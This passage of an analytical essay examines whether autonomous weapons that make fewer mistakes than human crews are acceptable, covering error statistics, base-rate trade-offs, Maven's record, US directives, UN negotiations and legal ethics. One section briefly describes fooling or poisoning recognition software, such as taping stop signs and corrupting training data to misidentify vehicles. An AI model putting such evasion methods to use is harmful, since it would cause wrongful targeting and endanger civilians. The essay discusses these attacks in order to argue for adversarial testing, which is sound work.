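| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result strongly favours Waymo, but the cars could still be worse than people around pedestrians or cyclists. Deaths are rarer still, and the Waymo cars had no fatal crashes, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of about 0.02. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that the cars were better. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's figure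 of 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so there may now be enough mileage to settle the question if someone matches the later crashes as carefully.

The human baseline here includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either how people do drive or how well a person could drive, but they measured only the first. An earlier study of insurance claims also compared Waymo with a stricter baseline, people driving the latest generation of cars, and Waymo's advantage in injury claims fell only from 92% to 90%.

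Even these data can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the federal reports from every company, including those that do not publish their mileage. About half of the driverless cars in the more serious crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injuries. Tow trucks also removed many automated cars with little damage because the cars could not resume driving themselves, which made some minor crashes look serious.

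Jang also found a problem with the companies' written accounts of their own crashes. In 26 cases, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that classified the crashes from the written accounts gave the same result in only 7 of them. Armed forces likewise write most of the reports on their own strikes.

War lacks most of what made the driving comparison possible. Waymo publishes its mileage, but nobody records how often soldiers look at a civilian and hold their fire. Police and insurers examine crashes, and injured people can make claims, whereas the survivors of a strike may never speak to an investigator. Investigators may also disagree for years about whether someone killed in a strike was a fighter, while a collision between two cars is usually clear. Above all, an enemy may deliberately try to cause targeting errors, whereas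 other drivers rarely try to make a Waymo crash.

### Published tests against people

Few published tests compare people and machines at recognising military targets. In the best known, Maven scored about 60% and human analysts 84%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that Maven did worse elsewhere. Readers can't tell from these scores how often Maven or the analysts mistook a harmless object for a target, so the scores can't be used as rates of wrongful engagement.

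*On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021), a peer-reviewed study, found that small neural networks matched or beat a human expert at classifying underwater targets in sonar images collected at sea. The data came from varied environments, which makes the result more convincing. But classifying an object on the seabed is a much narrower task than deciding whether to attack a person, who may be surrendering.

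Field exercises are usually closer to demonstrations than to trials. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which Maven picked out a decommissioned tank and soldiers confirmed the choice. Five years later, the US Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise still used old vehicles on a range. i-HLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype* reports that developers had trained the models to recognise these hulks as tanks. Such exercises test whether the software can pass a target to the guns, but they provide little evidence about how it handles crewed tanks that move and hide, and none about how it handles civilians.

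### What the Pentagon requires

American policy requires extensive testing of autonomous weapons but sets no public limit on errors. The US Department of Defense directive (DoD, 2023) defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This resembles an absolute standard but specifies no number. The directive also requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and further tests after changes to the system.

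In a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. He calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can rule out errors. But "sufficient" means little until someone states a maximum error rate and a level of confidence.

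The DoD (2024) manual on operational testing sets out some of the safeguards a fair trial needs. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and it must include unfamiliar examples. They must also evaluate how well people and the machine work together. The manual does not require them to compare the machine with people doing the same task unaided. It also excludes generative AI until testing methods mature, so it does not cover language models such as Claude.

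DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests done during development, and recommends continuous testing and deliberate attacks on the system. The checklist by Stumborg and colleagues comes closest to requiring a human baseline. Its questions include whether anyone has set a threshold for testing autonomous systems "with respect to their manned counterparts", and whether the rates of false positives and false negatives are known and acceptable. But the checklist is advice from a research organisation, and the department does not have to follow it.

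These tests require staff and facilities. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, warns against "gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity" to adopt AI faster, and recommends more investment in test environments and in teams that attack the systems.

### New theatres and enemies who adapt

Even a well-designed trial measures errors only on cases like the ones it included. Software that learns from examples can fail when the examples change, a problem known as distributional shift. According to ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, developers first trained Maven's image recognition on data from the Middle East. When US forces tried to use Maven to monitor the movement of refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great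 At Tactical Targeting* reports a similar failure after a smaller change. An experimental program that had learned to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at an angle failed when the Air Force asked it to find several from almost directly above.

People also make more mistakes in unfamiliar places. American soldiers, for example, used green lasers that Iraqi drivers took for a signal to go. But a soldier who learns of a misunderstanding can tell the next patrol that afternoon. New conditions may affect the machine and the crews differently, so a navy that moves its machine to a new sea should repeat the trial there with both.

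An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the cases a machine gets wrong. Suppose the navy's machine missed 2% of hostile boats in the trial, and every boat it missed had fishing nets on the bow. Once the enemy notices, every attacker will carry nets and the machine may miss nearly all of them. The 2% was an average over boats the navy chose, so it doesn't predict how many the machine will miss when the enemy decides what its boats look like. If the navy reprograms the machine to treat nets as suspicious, the machine may start attacking fishermen.

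ARI describes several subtler methods. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed limit sign. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the software learns to misidentify a certain type of vehicle. ARI concludes that people should stay in or on the loop because they can recognise such tricks. The tape would fool few drivers, but armies have deceived human observers with dummy tanks for generations. A fair trial should include a team that tries to fool both the people and the software, using the methods that work best against each.

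The Pentagon's directive requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's software using new data. That requirement is sensible against an enemy who adapts, but frequent reprogramming conflicts with the need for a long record of trials. Testers can rerun old cases on a new version overnight, but staging new ones takes time, and the enemy will be looking for cases the testers have not thought of. A force that reprograms its weapon every week will usually be fighting with a version whose error rate in that war nobody has measured.

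## Turning error rates into a decision

Suppose the navy has measured error rates that it trusts, for software it does not plan to change soon. Those rates may not settle whether to delegate, because a machine can miss fewer threats than a crew and still attack more harmless boats. The navy then has to decide how many more attacks on harmless boats it would accept to avoid one missed threat.

### One machine, two answers

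Take a busy strait in which the navy tracks 10,000 boats, 100 of them hostile (all the numbers are invented).

| | Machine | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile boats attacked (of 100) | 95 | 80 |
| Missed threats | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless boats attacked (of 9,900) | 99 (1%) | about 50 (0.5%) |

The machine stops 15 more attackers than the crew but attacks about 50 more harmless boats, or 3.3 for each additional attacker stopped (49.5 / 15). It is therefore better only if missing an attacker is more than 3.3 times as bad as attacking a harmless boat.

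Suppose that half of the 10,000 boats are hostile, as they might be during a mass attack, and that the machine and the crew have the same error rates as before. The machine stops 4,750 attackers and the crew 4,000, while the machine attacks 50 harmless boats and the crew 25. The machine therefore stops 750 more attackers but makes 25 more wrongful engagements, so the break-even figure falls to about 0.03. The navy should choose the machine unless it thinks a wrongful engagement is at least 30 times as bad as a missed threat.

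In general, let *b* be the base rate, the share of all boats that are hostile. Let Δ*d* be the machine's rate of attacking hostile boats minus the crew's, and Δ*f* its rate of attacking harmless boats minus the crew's. If both differences are positive, the machine is preferable when a missed threat is worse than *k* wrongful engagements, where

*k* = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (Δ*f* / Δ*d*).

In the strait, Δ*f* is 0.005 and Δ*d* is 0.15, so only the base rate changes the answer.

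| Share of boats that are hostile | Break-even figure (*k*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 33 |

With 4,000 harmless objects for each hostile one, roughly the ratio that Patriot crews faced in 2003, *k* would be about 130.

The navy must use the base rate of hostile boats it expects at sea, not the one in its trial. A trial needs many attackers to measure how many the crew and the machine each miss, so half the boats in it may be hostile, and a simple count of errors will then make this machine look better than it would be at sea. The navy also need not delegate the decision permanently. A commander could switch the machine on during a mass attack and return the decision to the crew afterwards, provided that someone notices when the attack is over.

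If the machine has a lower false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than the human, it can be expected to make fewer errors at every base rate, and nobody has to weigh one kind of error against the other.

### How bad is a missed threat?

Doctors face the same choice when they compare screening tests. *Mini-Cog versus Codex (cognitive disorders examination)* (Larner, 2020) used an equivalent formula to compare two short dementia tests in 162 patients. Mini-Cog found 2 more cases than Codex but raised 11 more false alarms. Larner assumed that finding a case was worth ten false alarms, which put Mini-Cog slightly ahead. Codex would have been ahead if finding a case were worth fewer than 5.5 false alarms.

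Few commanders could say how many mistaken strikes on fishing boats would be as bad as missing one attacker. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) put an easier question to doctors: how likely must cancer be before you would do a biopsy? A doctor who answers 10% accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a delayed diagnosis as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

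The navy can ask its commanders how likely it must be that a boat is hostile before they would fire. A commander who answers 50% treats the two errors as equally bad, and one who answers 90% treats a wrongful engagement as nine times as bad as a missed threat. The machine's break-even figure of 3.3 corresponds to an answer of 23% (1 / 4.3), so the machine suits this strait only if the navy is willing to fire at boats that are probably harmless.

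The navy should also compare both options with not firing at all. If a commander treats the errors as equally bad, using the crew is better than not firing, because the crew stops 80 attackers and attacks about 50 harmless boats. The machine stops 95 attackers but attacks 99 harmless boats, so not firing would be better than using it.

Suppliers of recognition software often report an F1 score, which combines the share of real targets found with the share of alarms that were correct. Combining them hides the judgement about which error is worse. When Assel and Vickers applied the F1 score to four hypothetical cancer tests, the test that missed the most cancers scored best.

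The right ratio also depends on the consequences of each error. If one missed attacker in ten would kill 200 sailors, a missed threat kills 20 sailors on average. If a wrongful engagement kills a fishing crew of four, the ratio is 5 and the machine is the better choice. But this counts only deaths. Some people will object to killing fishermen to protect sailors, who accepted the risk, and others will say a navy owes more to its own crews.

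No trial can settle that disagreement, but the navy can at least be open about it. *Composite endpoints for malaria case-management*, a medical paper about a similar trade-off, calls any such weighting subjective, but explicit and easy to change. It describes plotting the difference between two strategies across a range of base rates, and counting one as superior only where the whole confidence interval lies above zero. If the navy published such a plot, critics could put in their own ratio and see whether the answer changed.

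### How sure soldiers want to be

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a US Army weapons centre, reports the results of four questionnaires given out after exercises and online in 2023 and 2024. In one, 22 soldiers answered a similar question: how confident would an AI have to be before they acted on its output? The target was a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle, and the questions covered several phases of an attack. The soldiers wanted at least 60% confidence, and the averages were between 70% and 80%.

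Soldiers set stricter requirements when they answered in their own words. Some asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some for 100% accuracy with friendly forces and civilians, which no human crew achieves. A few said they would never use such a weapon. Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that the thresholds should be treated with caution because so few people answered. The averages also include phases before firing, when a mistake does less harm, so soldiers may want more confidence before they shoot than the averages suggest.

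Treating 75% as a threshold for firing would nevertheless mean that a wrongful engagement is three times as bad as a missed threat. By that standard, neither the machine nor the crew should fire in the strait where 1% of boats are hostile, because even the crew's 50 wrongful engagements outweigh the 80 attackers it stops. Where half the boats are hostile, both should be allowed to fire, and the machine is better.

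An AI's stated confidence is useful only if it matches reality, so that about 80% of the boats it rates 80% likely to be hostile are hostile. Software that meets this test in one place can fail it badly in another. Suppose it learned its ratings in waters where half the boats were hostile. In the strait, harmless boats outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1, so the 4 to 1 odds behind an 80% rating have to be divided by 99. A boat with that rating would have only about a 4% chance of being hostile, and a soldier who fired at every such boat would nearly always be wrong.

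Accuracy is also easy to confuse with confidence that a target is hostile, so a soldier who asks for 90% accuracy may get a weapon that is wrong in most of its attacks. A machine that correctly judged 90% of the hostile boats and 90% of the harmless ones in the strait would attack 990 harmless boats while stopping 90 attackers, which means more than nine in ten of its attacks would be mistakes.

The soldiers' other requests would help with both problems. They wanted to know a system's past success and failure rates in similar missions, and to see the results of tests by disinterested outsiders under difficult conditions.

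### When the number of strikes rises

If a force makes 100 strikes and 4% hit the wrong target, it hits 4 wrong targets. If a machine halves the error rate to 2% but the force now makes 300 strikes, it hits 6.

The force also hits 294 right targets instead of 96, which may or may not justify hitting two more wrong ones. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), such software lets a force generate more lawful targets, and generate them faster. The number of strikes can therefore grow without anyone breaking a rule.

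The additional strikes may be riskier, because a force would normally attack its best-supported targets first. Suppose the machine gets 1% of the first 100 strikes wrong and 2.5% of the next 200. The average is still 2%, but 5 of the 6 wrongful strikes come from the additional 200. If the force had used the machine but stopped after the first 100 strikes, it would have hit one wrong target.

There is some evidence from a real campaign in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the figures.

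| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike for about 19.

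None of this shows that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the earlier requirement of near certainty for strikes there. The official who led Maven's integration described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Harm per strike rose too, which is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but the looser rules could have hidden an improvement.

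A better detector can also create new opportunities for error. In Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State's leader, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the men inside died. A survivor said the men were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If he was right, two civilians would have lived had Maven not detected the vehicle. A trial that gives people and machines the same list of objects cannot detect this effect, because in actual use the machine adds objects that people would have missed.

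Strike counts are still a poor predictor of deaths. Airwars cautions that civilian harm is very hard to estimate from the number of munitions because it also depends on target types, population density, the rules of engagement and the quality of the intelligence. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* asks why civilian harm remains so high if AI systems are more precise. One possible answer is that there are more strikes, which a force can check if it knows its totals as well as its rates.

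### When every copy has the same fault

Two options with the same average error rate can have very different worst days. Suppose a fleet has 100 ships, and each crew has a 1% chance per day of wrongly attacking a boat, independently of the others. The software makes no mistakes in normal weather, but on 1% of days a certain kind of haze covers the whole region, and each ship's software attacks one harmless boat.

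The fleet averages one wrongful engagement a day with either crews or the software in charge. With crews, it has five or more on about one day in 300, and almost never ten. With the software, it has none on 99% of days and 100 on the other 1%. A hundred attacks on fishing boats in one day could start a war that the same number spread over three months would not. In that case, the average understates the software's danger.

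A 30-day trial could easily miss this, because there is a 74% chance (0.99^30) that the haze won't occur during it. The software would then have a perfect record, while the crews would have wrongly attacked about 30 boats. Testing more ships in the same month would not make the haze more likely to occur.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, mention that a failing autonomous weapon could cause "mass fratricide". But their mathematical model of a person and a machine classifying targets together does not cover shared faults, because it assumes that the two observe independently, for example because one relies on images and the other on radio signals. The assumption fails if both use the same database, as reportedly happened at Minab.

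Human errors are not fully independent either. For example, the order to label aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" encouraged other crews to make the same mistake as the crew of the *Vincennes*. Once someone finds a fault in software, engineers can correct every copy at once, whereas a navy has to retrain its crews one by one.

The navy could limit the damage by using two independently written programs, or by updating a few ships at a time. It could also suspend the software across the fleet after the first wrongful attack. That would prevent most of the 100 attacks if they were spread over a day, but not if they all happened within a minute.

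### The machine's real competitors

The comparison so far covers only the machine and the current crew. The navy could also improve the crew or use the software in a more limited way. The table adds three such options for the strait where 1% of boats are hostile, again with invented figures.

| Option | Hostile boats attacked | Harmless boats attacked | The autonomous machine is preferable if a missed threat is worse than ... |
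|---|---|---|---|
| Current crew | 80 | 50 | 3.3 wrongful engagements |
| Crew, with software that can only veto attacks | 76 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Crew, with software that warns of boats it may have overlooked | 90 | 60 | 7.8 |
| Crew with better training and displays | 88 | 40 | 8.4 |
| Autonomous machine | 95 | 99 | |

The machine beats all four alternatives only if a missed threat is worse than 8.4 wrongful engagements. It would have looked much easier to justify if compared only with the current crew.

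*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes a machine that can only veto strikes. This "MinAI", or minimally just machine, contrasts with "MaxAI", which could also decide to kill. MinAI would look for people and objects that nobody may attack, such as a person surrendering or a hospital marked with a red cross, and call off the strike if it found any. This is easier than judging everything that makes an attack lawful. In the paper's examples, software picked out red crosses on tents and trucks, and people with a white flag or raised hands.

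A machine that can only veto attacks can still wrongly stop a justified one. Devitt and colleagues expect this to be infrequent unless an enemy deliberately imitates protected people or symbols, and they suggest new legal restrictions to address such imitation. Those restrictions may not deter an enemy willing to attack hospitals. The machine also needs suitable sensors, since an infrared camera may not detect a red cross.

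Crews might also become careless if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. In the table, the veto stops 60% of the crew's wrongful engagements. If the crew began attempting two and a half times as many, that benefit would disappear, so the navy would have to test the crew and the veto together.

The navy could also have a person review the machine's choices. In an example from Douer and Meyer's model, once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets apart, the person accounts for less than 20% of what determines whether the weapon fires. The example assumes that the person is rational and knows how good the machine is.

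Other improvements need little or no AI. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that training in avoiding civilian harm was "negligible" in many American commands. He recommends better video, and procedures that counter confirmation bias by requiring someone to argue against the strike. Teams often have time to do this. The team that planned the 2021 Kabul strike had eight hours, and the one that attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 had one hour.

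Margulies also suggests that forces should base their goals on their own best past performance. The regular reviews that had helped American forces reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan later lapsed. If a force compares a machine with its people after such a lapse, a machine that does better may only match what the force used to achieve without it.

Some developers already aim to give AI a more limited role. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes one who wants AI to give a trained targeting officer better data and leave the decision to the officer. An officer working with AI has a separate error rate, which belongs in the table with the others.

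### Choosing a rule

A force that expects to consider many weapons needs a rule, and each of the obvious ones has a serious weakness when used alone.

| The machine must be ... | Weakness |
|---|---|
| No worse than the people who now decide | Approves a machine as bad as a poorly trained crew |
| Better than those people by a set margin | Rejects some slightly better machines, and still depends on how good the crew is |
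| Better than the best available alternative | Lets a force reject a machine in favour of training that it never provides |
| Below an absolute ceiling | Can reject a machine that does less harm than the crew, or approve one that does more |

"No worse than people" is also ambiguous, because the machine in the strait is worse on wrongful engagements but better on missed threats. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis 2018) discusses a version by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that avoids this ambiguity. They argue that an armed force should not protect itself by shifting risk onto the local population, so a machine must pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier does. The machine in the strait probably fails that test, however highly the navy values its ships. It could pass only if the attackers it stops would otherwise have killed many civilians, for example by ramming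 a ferry.

Lewis contrasts this with Robert Sparrow's view that the right standard is perfection, because we expect soldiers never to target civilians. Lewis replies that soldiers fall short of perfection in practice, and concludes that a machine may be acceptable in one setting but not in another. He adds that a force that meets the human standard should keep trying to do better.

Requiring the machine to outperform human crews by a margin is useful because measured error rates are uncertain and a trial may not reveal a fault shared across machines. However, the margin has no natural size, and a large one keeps some crews in charge even though they make more errors than the machine would.

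Unlike the comparative rules, an absolute ceiling on the total number of wrongful engagements per month can limit the harm from an increase in strikes. A ceiling of 4 would have allowed the 100 strikes with a 4% error rate but forbidden the 300 with a 2% rate, because 2% of 300 is 6. There also needs to be a consequence for exceeding the ceiling. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after an attack causes grave civilian harm.

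I think the best policy is to require a machine to beat the best alternative that the force will actually pay for, by enough to cover the uncertainty in the measurements. The force should also set a ceiling on the monthly total, for crews as well as machines. If both the crew and the machine exceed it, rejecting the machine would leave the crew to do the harm, so the force should change its orders or stop attacking boats in that strait. A machine that passes every test could still be unlawful for reasons unrelated to its error rate.

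### Checking a claim that a weapon "makes fewer mistakes than soldiers"

- **Which mistakes?** Ask for wrongful engagements and missed threats separately, with the same denominator for people and machine.
- **Which soldiers?** Find out how well trained, equipped and rested they were, and whether they had the same information and time.
- **How common were real targets?** Recalculate the result with the base rate expected in the war.
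- **Which error counts as worse?** Ask who chose the ratio, and whether a different one would change the answer.
- **How many strikes?** Multiply each error rate by the number of strikes the force expects to make with that option.
- **How bad could one day be?** Ask how many weapons share the software, and how quickly someone could stop them all.
- **What else did the force try?** Look for results from better-trained crews, better displays, and software that only warns or vetoes.
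- **Who counted?** Ask for the number of trials, the confidence interval, and the name of someone independent who checked the errors.

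## Whether a lower error rate is enough in law and ethics

A machine could pass all eight of those checks and still be illegal to use. The law of war judges each attack by what the attacker did and knew, and it is no excuse that someone else would have made more mistakes.

### What the law asks of each attack

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. All three appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, although it accepts similar duties.

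*Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, says that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A lawyer would therefore ask whether the commander who activated the weapon met those obligations, given what the commander knew or should have known.

If a fleet's software fails only in a rare kind of haze, its average error rate over a year can be lower than the crews'. A commander who knows about the fault and leaves the software on in that haze still breaches the duty of precaution.

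A wrongful attack does not necessarily break the law. A crew that fires on a fishing boat after reasonable checks may have acted lawfully, because the law judges people on the information they had at the time. A machine could therefore make fewer wrongful attacks than a crew but more unlawful ones, if its commanders used it when they knew it was likely to fail.

Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must also treat that person as one. The Protocol sets no percentage for how much doubt is too much. In the invented strait where 1% of boats are hostile, 99 of the machine's 194 attacks (51%) hit harmless boats, as do about 50 of the crew's 130 (38%). A commander who knew either figure could hardly claim to have no doubt, so the law might well forbid both the machine's attacks and the crew's.

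Proportionality depends even less on target recognition. The same expected harm to civilians might be lawful in an attack on a headquarters but unlawful in an attack on a single truck. A machine that identified every truck correctly could still make a disproportionate attack by striking one beside a crowded market.

### Does precaution favour the more accurate machine?

A good counterargument is that if attackers must choose the means that minimise civilian harm, a navy whose crews wrongly attack 8 in 1,000 harmless boats seems to have a duty to use a machine that wrongly attacks 3 in 1,000.

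Lawyers have debated a similar question about precision-guided bombs. They usually answer that no rule obliges a force to buy such bombs or always use them, but that a commander who has one available may have to use it if nothing else would spare nearby civilians. By the same reasoning, a navy that already owned the better machine could need a good reason to leave it switched off.

However, the argument applies only to choices between lawful options, so a machine that cannot recognise surrender does not become lawful where people are surrendering just because crews there do badly. It also requires comparing every feasible option. In the strait, a crew with software that can only veto attacks hits 20 harmless boats, compared with 50 for the crew alone and 99 for the autonomous machine, so precaution favours the crew with the veto software. The navy could defend the autonomous machine only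 by arguing that the alternatives are not feasible because they let too many attackers through.

This argument depends on error data more than any other legal argument here, and the data have to come from conditions like those of the attack. A commander choosing a weapon for an attack in a foggy harbour needs to know its error rate in foggy harbours.

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues from his experience commanding the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi military had placed air defence weapons next to legally protected sites, so he ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. The bombs were accurate enough to destroy the weapons by impact alone, in places where an explosive bomb would have been unlawful. He expects autonomous weapons to make more attacks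 of this kind possible.

Deptula expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets. Software does not suffer from hunger, stress or lack of sleep, and an uncrewed aircraft can circle for longer before it has to act. He adds that faster attacks could end a war sooner and save lives on both sides.

The inert bombs are good evidence that accuracy can protect civilians. But people chose those targets, so the example does not show that a machine would choose well. A remotely piloted drone can also circle for hours while a person decides, though time alone does not ensure a correct identification. The drone crew in Uruzgan watched the convoy for three and a half hours and still misidentified it. Deptula describes what autonomous weapons could do but gives no error rates.

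One of his legal arguments fails. He writes that autonomous weapons can select targets "by definition" and are therefore not indiscriminate. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's definition is broad enough to include landmines, which select whoever steps on them and cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

Deptula's strategic argument is harder to answer. He says that Russia and China are developing autonomous weapons, and that a country that gives them up risks defeat by states that ignore the law. This argument does not depend on machines making fewer mistakes than people, because a government might accept a machine that makes more if defeat would be bad enough. Deptula does not go that far, and insists that autonomous weapons must obey the law of war like any others.

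### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, lists changes to it in 2017 and 2023. The 2023 text still seems to be in force, since Lundgren and Wood cited it as the department's definition in November 2026.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Anyone who authorises or operates one must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Several senior officials must approve development, and the technology must be transparent to the relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain it.

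These requirements include no human baseline, and the directive sets no maximum rate for the failures developers are meant to minimise. A weapon could therefore in principle pass while making twice as many mistakes as a crew, or fail while making half as many.

Deveraux finds that the directive regulates development strictly but gives commanders little guidance on using the weapons afterwards. He proposes that the Pentagon certify the people who plan these missions, set out what a commander must do before launching a weapon, restrict targets and situations, and investigate unintended attacks. He also suggests a database of mishaps like the one the department keeps for aviation safety. Such a database could provide the machine error rates needed for a comparison with humans, if it also recorded how often the weapons were used and what they correctly did not attack.

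### The UN talks in 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final text omits the drafts' references to ethical considerations, predictability and reliability, and the reference to reliability was the closest the drafts came to mentioning an error rate.

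The December 2025 draft contains no human baseline. It would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also recommends realistic testing, measures against automation bias, and limits on where a weapon operates, for how long, and how many attacks it can make on its own. The limit on attacks would work much like a monthly ceiling on wrongful engagements. The group's chair also mentioned no comparison with people when he summarised the final report at a preparatory meeting.

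One government made a loosely comparative argument. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate said, without giving figures, that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

States also interpret the agreed wording differently. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

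The final report's description of these weapons also makes their error rates harder to measure. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, whereas the final version requires only that the parts operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that in a military network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the weapon that fires may all change with the circumstances. Each combination could have its own error rate, so a test of one might be a poor guide to another.

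In November, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what to do with the report. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can veto a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". At about 3:30 on the last morning, "elaborate" replaced it, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News also describes the result as a softened agreement.

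The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes rules that would restrict autonomous weapons by target, whatever their error rate. ICRC (2026) would ban those that target people directly and allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A fishing boat full of explosives is a lawful target because of how the attackers are using it, not by nature, so the navy's machine would be illegal even if it never made a mistake.

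### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic applied an absolute standard of its own when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that the best AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

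The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but must be free to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) see the dispute as reflecting a tension between civilian control of AI and states' demand to run their own security policy.

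Better data could answer Amodei's objection, because it concerns how reliable the models were rather than what machines may do in principle. The objection was also partly comparative, since he doubted that such weapons could match the judgment of trained troops. But he gave no error rate for either and didn't say what rate would be good enough. Without that threshold, neither the company nor its customer could tell when a newer model was reliable enough.

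The Pentagon's answer addressed who should decide and did not dispute the claim about reliability. It has some force on that point, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. But "all lawful purposes" leaves reliability to the law and to Directive 3000.09, and neither specifies an error rate.

### Who can fairly take the blame?

Philosophers have raised objections that do not depend on reliability. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's wrongful killings. He starts from the premise that soldiers can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths they cause. It seems unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong target. It also seems unfair to blame the commander, who sent the weapon out but did not choose its victim. Punishing the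 machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer.

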